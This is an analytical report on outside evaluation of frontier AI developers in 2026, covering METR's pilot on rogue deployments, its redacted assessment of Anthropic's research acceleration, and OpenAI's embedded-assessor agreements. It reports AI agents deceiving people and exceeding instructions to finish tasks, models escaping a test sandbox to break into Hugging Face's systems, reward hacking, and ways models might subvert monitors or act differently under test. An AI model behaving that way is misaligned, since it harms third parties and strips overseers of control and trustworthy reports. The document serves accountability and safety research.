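2. Through questionnaires and other exchanges, each supplied non-public information about its models' capabilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
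5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. It made minor edits in response to their comments, but it did not need their approval.

The pilot assessed companies instead of individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals regardless of release schedules. This suits the risk much better than a test just before release, because a company may use a model internally for months while its staff give it more tools and permissions, and outsiders can't tell from a release date when that starts.

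METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised its evidence around means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them).

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement.

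To assess motive, METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment or standard tests of a model's tendencies. It relied more on real incidents, including some that the companies had reported privately, and on cheating in its own tasks. This was a reasonable response to evaluation awareness, since an incident during ordinary work is harder to dismiss as behavior put on for a test. The agents often deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power, but it could count only the incidents that somebody had noticed and chosen to report.

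METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. A determined company could still have found and shut down a large one. METR expected this to become less true within months, and the conclusion was already two months old when the public read it. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

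A single company could not easily have produced this assessment, because it would not have had its rivals' models or incident records. METR had more editorial freedom than in its earlier work and used it to publish a conclusion that was not especially flattering to anyone. But the companies kept a good deal of control.

A company could leave the pilot unannounced until it approved the disclosure of any non-public information. The order of the steps suggests it could have read METR's private report about itself before leaving. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading unfavorable reports, the public would still have seen an assessment of four companies and might reasonably have taken it as typical of the industry. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out, so they cannot infer anything from the absence of other developers. Announcing the participants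 at the start would have fixed this, though some might then have refused to join.

Companies could also have METR remove or anonymise information about them. METR mentioned a redaction in the public report only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. It had to leave out several interesting details that supported its main claims.

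METR said it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions, but said the pilot had not been designed to provide robust accountability.

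Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is good practice, but the decision not to compare companies has a bigger downside. Legislators and employees choosing where to work would like to know whether all four companies had similar weaknesses or one was much worse than the rest. Competition over safety can't achieve much if nobody outside knows which company is ahead. But four rivals might never have opened their internal models to the same evaluator if they had expected it to rank them.

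Money was probably not the main pressure. METR takes no fees for risk assessments, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. METR could replace a lost donor, but not a company that stops cooperating, because only that company can provide its internal models. More funding would help evaluators hire people and run longer tests, but they would still depend on the companies for access.

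### The security cost of access

Every outsider with access to an unreleased model gives attackers another way to reach it. In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which proposes a way to manage this problem. It draws on three workshops and individual consultations involving 39 experts. Google supported the project, and a developer has some interest in emphasising the dangers of access, but Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert also complained that strict limits had kept independent researchers from doing meaningful tests.

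They identified seven kinds of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen credentials
- access that stays open after it should have ended

They then rated these risks for six types of access, from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. The ratings are indicative and based on expert discussion rather than a count of past attacks. They are still useful because outsiders can ask a company that refuses access in general which risk it has in mind and whether a narrower form of access would avoid it.

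Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* warns that write access to a model's internals could let an attacker corrupt its behaviour without setting off an alarm. This is awkward for evaluators, because changing a model is also one of the best ways to study it. A company could reduce the danger by letting evaluators alter a separate copy that it never deploys. Developers also have no standard procedure for withdrawing access, so an evaluator may keep it long after finishing the work.

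METR's own experience supports this worry. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. It sorts its data into four categories, which help show how serious the incidents were.

| METR's category, from least to most sensitive | Examples | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Public test results | Nothing to protect |
| Generic model access | Keys and unpublished results for public models | Attackers stole a key and used it for three weeks |
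| Sensitive model access | Unreleased models, hidden chains of thought, models without safeguards | Some outputs were exposed by mistake, but METR believes no attacker read them |
| Highly sensitive information | Model design, training methods, release dates, internal incidents | No known access by attackers |

In March, a researcher without access to sensitive data had put an application on a personal server, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. An attacker took a key for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice, partly because it often runs very large tests and partly because the developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill. The episode gives some idea of how much the companies' in-kind support is worth.

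The events of May were closer to the danger developers fear. METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. The hackers probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to read unpublished test data in a database. The database should have contained nothing sensitive, but it included some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had some incidental contact with the same system, but METR saw no sign that they had found the flaw or read any private data.

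METR called both incidents near-misses. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and set up monitoring for unusual use of its keys. METR deserves credit for being open about the incidents, and companies have had intrusions too. But a non-profit with a small security staff will find it hard to protect secrets from well-funded criminals, let alone governments.

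METR ranks information about model design, training and internal incidents as more sensitive than access to an unreleased model. Much of the value of its reviews of Anthropic came from this kind of information. An evaluator who asks for a company's records instead of direct access to its model may therefore be asking for something the company has even more reason to protect.

Outside testing can also endanger people who aren't involved in it. All four break-ins Anthropic examined happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same evaluation partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests. A helpful-only model gives a much better measure of ability, but for the same reason it does more damage if it can reach systems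 outside the test environment. METR said an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

A company can avoid some of these risks by having evaluators work on its own systems, where it controls the credentials and can watch for misuse. METR's later work with Anthropic moved in that direction, under terms that let METR disclose whether redactions affected its findings, as its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains. Evaluators then have fewer secrets to guard, but they depend on the company for the tools and records they need.

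## METR's assessment inside Anthropic and its redacted evidence

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which outsiders had almost no way to determine. They were embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work within a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

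### The September pledge and the October terms

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He also committed Anthropic to stronger assessment by independent third parties.

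Anthropic followed with details on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators would therefore study the private material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

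METR's team had started the project on 12 August, a month before Amodei made the pledge in his essay. In March, one METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. The essay did, however, make it more awkward for Anthropic to end the arrangement quietly.

Anthropic set two standards for its evaluators. They should be expert in assessing frontier models, including how evaluations can go wrong. They should also be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally.

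METR had described its approach a day earlier, on 14 October. Under that approach, it may tell readers whether a company has used its right to redact and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed. These terms were better than those of METR's previous review of Anthropic, which would have let Anthropic veto publication.

### How METR did the work

The fullest account of the design is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from a site that reports on AI incidents. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked for a little over eleven weeks, until 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's time. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. Anthropic gave the team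 free tokens, the units of text developers use to measure and charge for model use, and METR used most of them to analyse data.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR got more access than it expected, but it neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic's employees use those models in their daily work, so "employee-like" is a slightly generous description of METR's access.

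This limitation matters less than it would in a safety test. METR wanted to know how quickly models were improving, which required scores for many models over a long period, so a few weeks with the newest one would have added little. But METR had to work from scores and records that Anthropic supplied.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also narrowed the assessment partway through by dropping METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic cannot have been reacting to an unwelcome finding from METR, though it presumably knew its own figures. Readers of Amodei's essay, which appeals for safety work to catch up, would have had good reason to want the check, because it concerned how much computing power Anthropic gives that work.

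The speed of publication was a clear success. METR published seven days after the work ended, compared with about two months for its four-company report.

### The estimate

METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade. The conclusion is based on several numbers, which don't all measure the same thing.

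| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| About 2 | The overall judgement of most of METR's team, which also used evidence the public cannot see |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not have surprised METR |
| 1.9 | Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, relative to its earlier growth |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval around 1.9 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates from the same index under other reasonable methods |
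| 1.4 | The estimate when METR included models from all developers |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose in the previous nineteen months or so. A ratio of 1.9 means that they rose nearly twice as fast in the later period. Some news reports inaccurately described this as twice the pace of "a year ago".

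The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on how METR assumed task difficulty is distributed. Different assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would be barely any acceleration, to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. This problem grows as models approach the maximum score on existing benchmarks, because the remaining points are then a poor measure of how much better a new model is.

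METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case the comparison understates Anthropic's progress. Only the first explanation would be a reason to lower the headline estimate.

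Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was much more confident about training compute, and firmly ruled out its faster growth as the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This roughly fits Anthropic's view in April that human research explained the faster progress before Mythos Preview.

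The 80% is a subjective estimate, and the evidence behind it is mixed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave these polls very little weight. The gap between 12 and 2 isn't surprising, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result, and many experiments lead nowhere.

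METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration METR measured came mostly from people doing research with AI help.

### What the unreleased models changed

An outsider could have calculated a growth rate from public models, and some had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares METR's result with an earlier estimate of about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system cards. Scores from recent internal models raised this to about 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human help.)

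The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the uncertainty. The unreleased models were more useful in helping METR judge whether progress had become permanently faster or had jumped once, when Mythos appeared.

Suppose, for illustration, that an index normally rises by one point a month. A research breakthrough might add six points at once, after which the index returns to its usual pace. Alternatively, the pace might double to two points a month and stay there. In both cases the index has risen by 12 points after six months, so someone who sees only a model from that month cannot tell which happened. By the tenth month, the index has risen by 16 points in the first case and 20 in the second. A company that already has the tenth-month model can tell which happened, but the public has to wait for the model's release, which may never happen.

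A single jump in capability would not require governments to act much faster, but a lasting doubling in the pace of progress would halve the time they have to prepare for any given level of capability. Mowshowitz had always doubted the single jump but thought it a valid reading of the public data until METR added the internal models, after which he considered it untenable. Brinsa reports only that the internal models made a lasting change look more plausible.

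METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This seems right, because a model can start speeding up research that day whether or not the company ever sells it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

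METR was right about this. The public wording wasn't false, since it was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But a reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have guessed that the company thought it could plausibly have passed 2 already. An outsider could not have noticed the problem without the private text.

Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR's headline figure compares the present with the past. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI is then multiplying the pace by

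2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

On these numbers, Anthropic could truthfully say that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even though that speed had doubled. The calculation adds the effects of the two causes together, but they may not combine that way. If the overall pace were three times the old one, the same method would give a speedup from AI of about 2.1 times.

The number two matters because Anthropic built it into its own safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version of the policy in force since July sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it under two conditions:

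1. The company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research caused the increase, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

In the week of METR's report, Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, thought Anthropic had already met it. Separately, METR published a review of the August risk report, covering the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

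Cotra's reading is reasonable but depends on the baseline. Her summary of the policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR's main comparison uses the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR listed an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace had been 20% above the average for that period, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6, still some way below the threshold. Someone with the full record could calculate the ratio against the fastest sustained rate. The public has to choose between the company's "may imminently" and the judgement of a METR employee who had not seen the record either.

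### What Anthropic removed

At the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. A table in the report lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the main omissions are key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

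In October, Anthropic had said it could not publish material useful to malicious actors or commercially sensitive material, such as details of compute and training. The commercial exception might be narrow in an assessment of biological risk, but compute and training are most of the subject in an assessment of how fast a company improves its models. The contractual right went beyond these two categories and covered any non-public information. The October explanation is therefore best read as Anthropic's account of how it meant to use that right, not as a limit on it.

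Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote on X that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. McCandlish also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

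Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a serious one. If METR had explained which techniques produced the most progress, rivals would have copied them, and people who want AI development to slow down should want that even less than Anthropic's shareholders do. But the reason applies better to some of the missing evidence than to the rest. A rounded estimate of how much algorithms had improved would help a competitor much less than a description of a training method, because it wouldn't reveal how the improvement was made. Withholding the evidence also served Anthropic's commercial interest, so an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

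The most important omission is probably the analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic removed. METR found no obvious obstacle that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, and people have drawn dramatic conclusions from this. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and Cotra describes a similar extrapolation that reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether these forecasts are sensible depends heavily on what might slow progress, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. METR's conclusion about bottlenecks is useful evidence, but it is much weaker than an argument that other researchers could examine.

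METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. Its team was not unanimous. METR may still have had a stronger case than it could publish, as Mowshowitz takes it to be implying. Wider review is most useful for ambiguous evidence like this, because a third group might reasonably interpret it differently. Koppl made the same point about crime laboratories.

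Anthropic could reduce the problem without publishing its methods. It could give the same private data to another of its evaluators, without revealing METR's estimate, and let both publish their numbers together. Close agreement would make the estimate much more credible. Anthropic could also promise to release the redacted passages after a fixed delay. If Anthropic is making two years of progress in one, its technical secrets should lose their value to competitors sooner than they used to, so the delay could be fairly short.

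### The letter to the parliamentary committee

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report and asked about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December.

White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and repeated its explanation of the redactions. Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing evidence because the information was so sensitive. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

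The candour is welcome, but the argument against sharing the full text with the committee is weaker than the argument against publishing it. Anthropic worries that rivals will learn from the details. Letting a member of Parliament read the document in a locked room, without taking a copy, is much less risky than posting it on METR's website. White's letter neither offered such an arrangement nor explained why it would be unsafe. There may be a reason, since committees can leak and their members may want to use what they have read. The company could still have offered to let the AI Security Institute, with which it already works, read the full text and advise the committee. That wouldn't have been perfectly independent either, because the Institute is one of METR's funders.

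White's letter also mentions a new essay by Amodei that proposes principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A legislature that took up this proposal would have to decide how to measure the speed, where to set the limit and how to tell when a company had exceeded it. The redacted measures are some of the best evidence for all three decisions. Anthropic is asking legislators to regulate recursive self-improvement while declining to show them its most informative measurements of it.

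Commons committees can formally call for documents, but Parliament has few practical ways to enforce such a demand, particularly against a company based in San Francisco.

### METR's independence

When the public can't check the evidence, it has to decide how far to trust the evaluator. SE Gyges had raised this issue before the assessment appeared, in a September essay titled *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

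Concerns about money are the easiest to answer. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on advanced models. The free tokens Anthropic provides are worth a lot, but after METR's recent fundraising, Anthropic could not easily ruin it by withdrawing them.

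Personal ties are harder to deal with. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It is reassuring that the person declined, and many organisations would have disclosed less. But few people can do this work, and most of their other potential employers are the companies they assess, so even an evaluator with strict rules will struggle to hire only people who would never want to work at Anthropic.

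The most serious problem is that METR needed Anthropic's permission to do an embedded assessment of the company, although by Anthropic's own standard an evaluator should not depend operationally on it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR itself noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure did not decide the result. METR put its complaint about the redactions in the first paragraph, objected to the August wording and found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold months earlier. Two weeks before, its reviewers had called another part of the same risk report far from adequate. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that its researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR published a figure well above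 what its team had expected, which is a good sign.

On the other hand, a finding that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast is not obviously bad for Anthropic. The company was preparing for what could have been the largest public share sale ever, and investors may like a business whose research is accelerating. The report also supported Amodei's argument that the industry needs to slow down. A harder test of METR's independence would be a conclusion that damaged the company both commercially and politically, for example that it had misled the public about a serious accident. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would let METR publish such a conclusion in full.

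### Comparison with resident bank examiners

Embedded evaluators have a much longer history in banking. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve assign teams of examiners to the largest banks, and some have worked inside the bank year-round. They read internal records, talk to staff and follow problems as they develop. METR's team did similar work but had very different powers.

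| | METR at Anthropic | Resident examiners at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Agreement with the company | Federal law |
| Refusing a request | Anthropic could decline | The bank generally cannot |
| Power to order changes | None | Their agencies can issue binding orders, impose fines and remove managers |
| Publication | Conclusions, without what Anthropic removes | Examination findings are mostly confidential |
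| Moving to the company | METR disclosed a job offer and had a colleague review the work | Senior examiners must usually wait a year |

The most important difference is that the law lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank that disliked the direction of an examination could not cancel part of it, as Anthropic did with the check on computing power.

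Bank examiners tell the public less than METR does, however. Their reports are confidential, partly because news of a weakness could start a run on the bank. People accept this because the agencies can act on what they find. A depositor doesn't need to read the examination report if the regulator can force the bank to hold more capital. METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on persuading others, and redactions weaken METR much more than confidentiality weakens a bank regulator.

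Examiners also work with established rules about capital, accounting and lending. Nothing similar exists for the danger of losing control of an AI system. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is therefore premature. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. If evidence stays private and evaluators publish mainly their judgements, other researchers cannot test the methods, and standards will be hard to develop. This is a strong objection to relying on embedded evaluators alone, but a weaker one to having them, since otherwise nobody outside Anthropic would have seen the evidence in this case.

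Legal power has not protected bank examiners from capture, in which supervisors adopt the outlook of the company they supervise or become reluctant to challenge it. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and staff who were afraid to speak up. Three years later, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. Segarra claimed that superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest. She also released secret recordings in which colleagues seemed hesitant to confront the bank. The New York Fed denied that it dismissed her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

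These cases suggest that capture can happen without bribery or even much bad faith, though they don't show how often it happens. People who sit with a company's staff every day depend on them for explanations and want to stay on good terms. METR's team was inside Anthropic for only eleven weeks, which limits the risk. If embedded evaluation becomes permanent, evaluation organizations could rotate their staff between companies and have colleagues who have never worked on site review the conclusions. But each new evaluator would need weeks to learn how a company works, and developers will worry about someone who has just come from a rival.

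### The proposal to subpoena Anthropic

The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz endorsed the idea and suggested that Congress should want to see METR's full report and everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know about the subject. Mowshowitz still praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and preferred a redacted report to none.

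A subpoena would address the problem Byrne's committee faced. Congress can compel a company in its jurisdiction to produce documents, and it does not have to accept commercial sensitivity as sufficient reason to withhold them. It could also receive the documents in private, which would resolve much of the concern about rivals.

There are two good reasons for caution about a congressional subpoena. Anthropic exposed itself to this demand by letting METR in and allowing it to reveal that important evidence was missing, while a developer that had refused any assessment would have no redacted report for Congress to ask about. If Congress pursued only Anthropic, other companies might conclude that cooperation is a mistake, so it would be fairer to subpoena the same measurements from every frontier developer. A subpoena might also make employees less open. METR learned a good deal from voluntary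 conversations with about fifteen people, who might have been much more guarded if they had expected a congressional committee to read the notes.

Congress would also have to interpret any documents it obtained by subpoena. METR needed eleven weeks and help from Anthropic's researchers to interpret the data, and its team still disagreed about the result. Congressional staff would need expert help too, preferably from people whose future access doesn't depend on Anthropic.

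## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

OpenAI brought outside investigators into its offices in the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems. In November it signed agreements with four organisations for longer assessments of how it trains, tests and monitors its models. These assessors will see records that no API user can reach, but will have much less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

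### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models internally in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to restrict their internet access. The models got around the restrictions and broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of recent incidents, which it attributes to weak monitoring and containment inside the companies.

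METR and Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI for six days to investigate how the agents had behaved. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

These limits made some important questions hard to settle. An investigator who can query a model can put it in a similar situation and change one detail, for example by telling it clearly that the target belongs to a real company. If the model then stops, it may have misunderstood the original situation, but if it carries on, the problem is more serious. METR and Redwood Research could only study what the model had already done. Without the infrastructure data, they presumably also had to rely partly on OpenAI to learn which systems the agents had reached.

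### Why testing the finished model would have been too late

Outside testers have often received models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is clearly right about timing.

Giving outsiders an earlier checkpoint would solve only part of the problem. The breach required a model that looked for a way out, a sandbox it could escape and monitoring that failed to stop it in time. A tester with API access can examine only the model. Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, also says that much of the risk from AI depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment.

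Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, including intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo was preparing to offer this kind of work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on trusting Apollo.

### The four agreements

On 22 September, OpenAI had published what it wanted from outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted to organise the work around "safety claims", which are specific assertions about a model that can be tested against evidence. A "safety case" combines these claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. The safety case must also state its assumptions and the remaining risk. OpenAI wanted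 assessors to check whether the evidence held up, whether staff had followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training had rewarded deception.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms. Two of the assessors published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

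| Assessor | Question | Access | Team and time | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones; training data and records; monitoring systems; approved staff | Six people for four months | The public, through two reports |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Model internals, using Goodfire's own software | Interpretability researchers, in a continuing collaboration | OpenAI's researchers, with some findings for the public |
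| METR | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A first phase, with a separate test of OpenAI's monitors to follow | The public, after redactions |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with raw chains of thought; selected internal tests; transcripts; safety case documents | Six weeks from early December | The public and a board committee |

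METR can decide what to search for within the training run, which should help it find problems that OpenAI has not thought of. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is assessing the tests rather than the models. This is useful because, as Cotra notes, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, could produce that result.

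Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a different kind of agreement from the other three assessors, because OpenAI's own researchers will be the main users of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't mainly a way for outsiders to judge them. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down, which is a mildly good sign for Goodfire's independence.

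None of the four questions is mainly about whether OpenAI's sandboxes would contain its agents, which is surprising after the Hugging Face breach. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict them, and model alignment. OpenAI's agreements concentrate on alignment, with some attention to monitoring. The September document included a request for tests of how agents interact with sandboxes and access controls, so OpenAI may add such tests later.

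### What would confirm or refute Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment has the clearest structure. It asks whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that developers use to align and control them or their successors. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not create incentives for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
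3. No model has attempted subversion during internal use.
4. People could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argued that a developer must be able to make claims like these confidently to continue safely. It did not treat any single claim as sufficient. The examples of evidence below are illustrative, not Apollo's published test plan.

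An assessor could refute the claim about training by finding tasks in which a model earned a higher score for disabling a check, hiding what it had done or tampering with the program that graded it. The case against the claim would be stronger if such behaviour became more common from one checkpoint to the next. Confirming the claim would be much harder, because the assessor would need a full list of the training tasks, a good sample of high-scoring transcripts, and evidence that OpenAI had fixed faulty tasks before they did much damage. The claim deserves careful scrutiny because Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues.

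A single reproducible example of subversion in a realistic test would refute the claim about testing. The value of a clean result depends on how well the tests detect subversion. One way to check this would be to train a copy of the model to subvert its developers in known ways and run the same tests on the copy. If the copy passes, the original model's pass means very little. Even if the tests catch the copy, they might miss a model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested.

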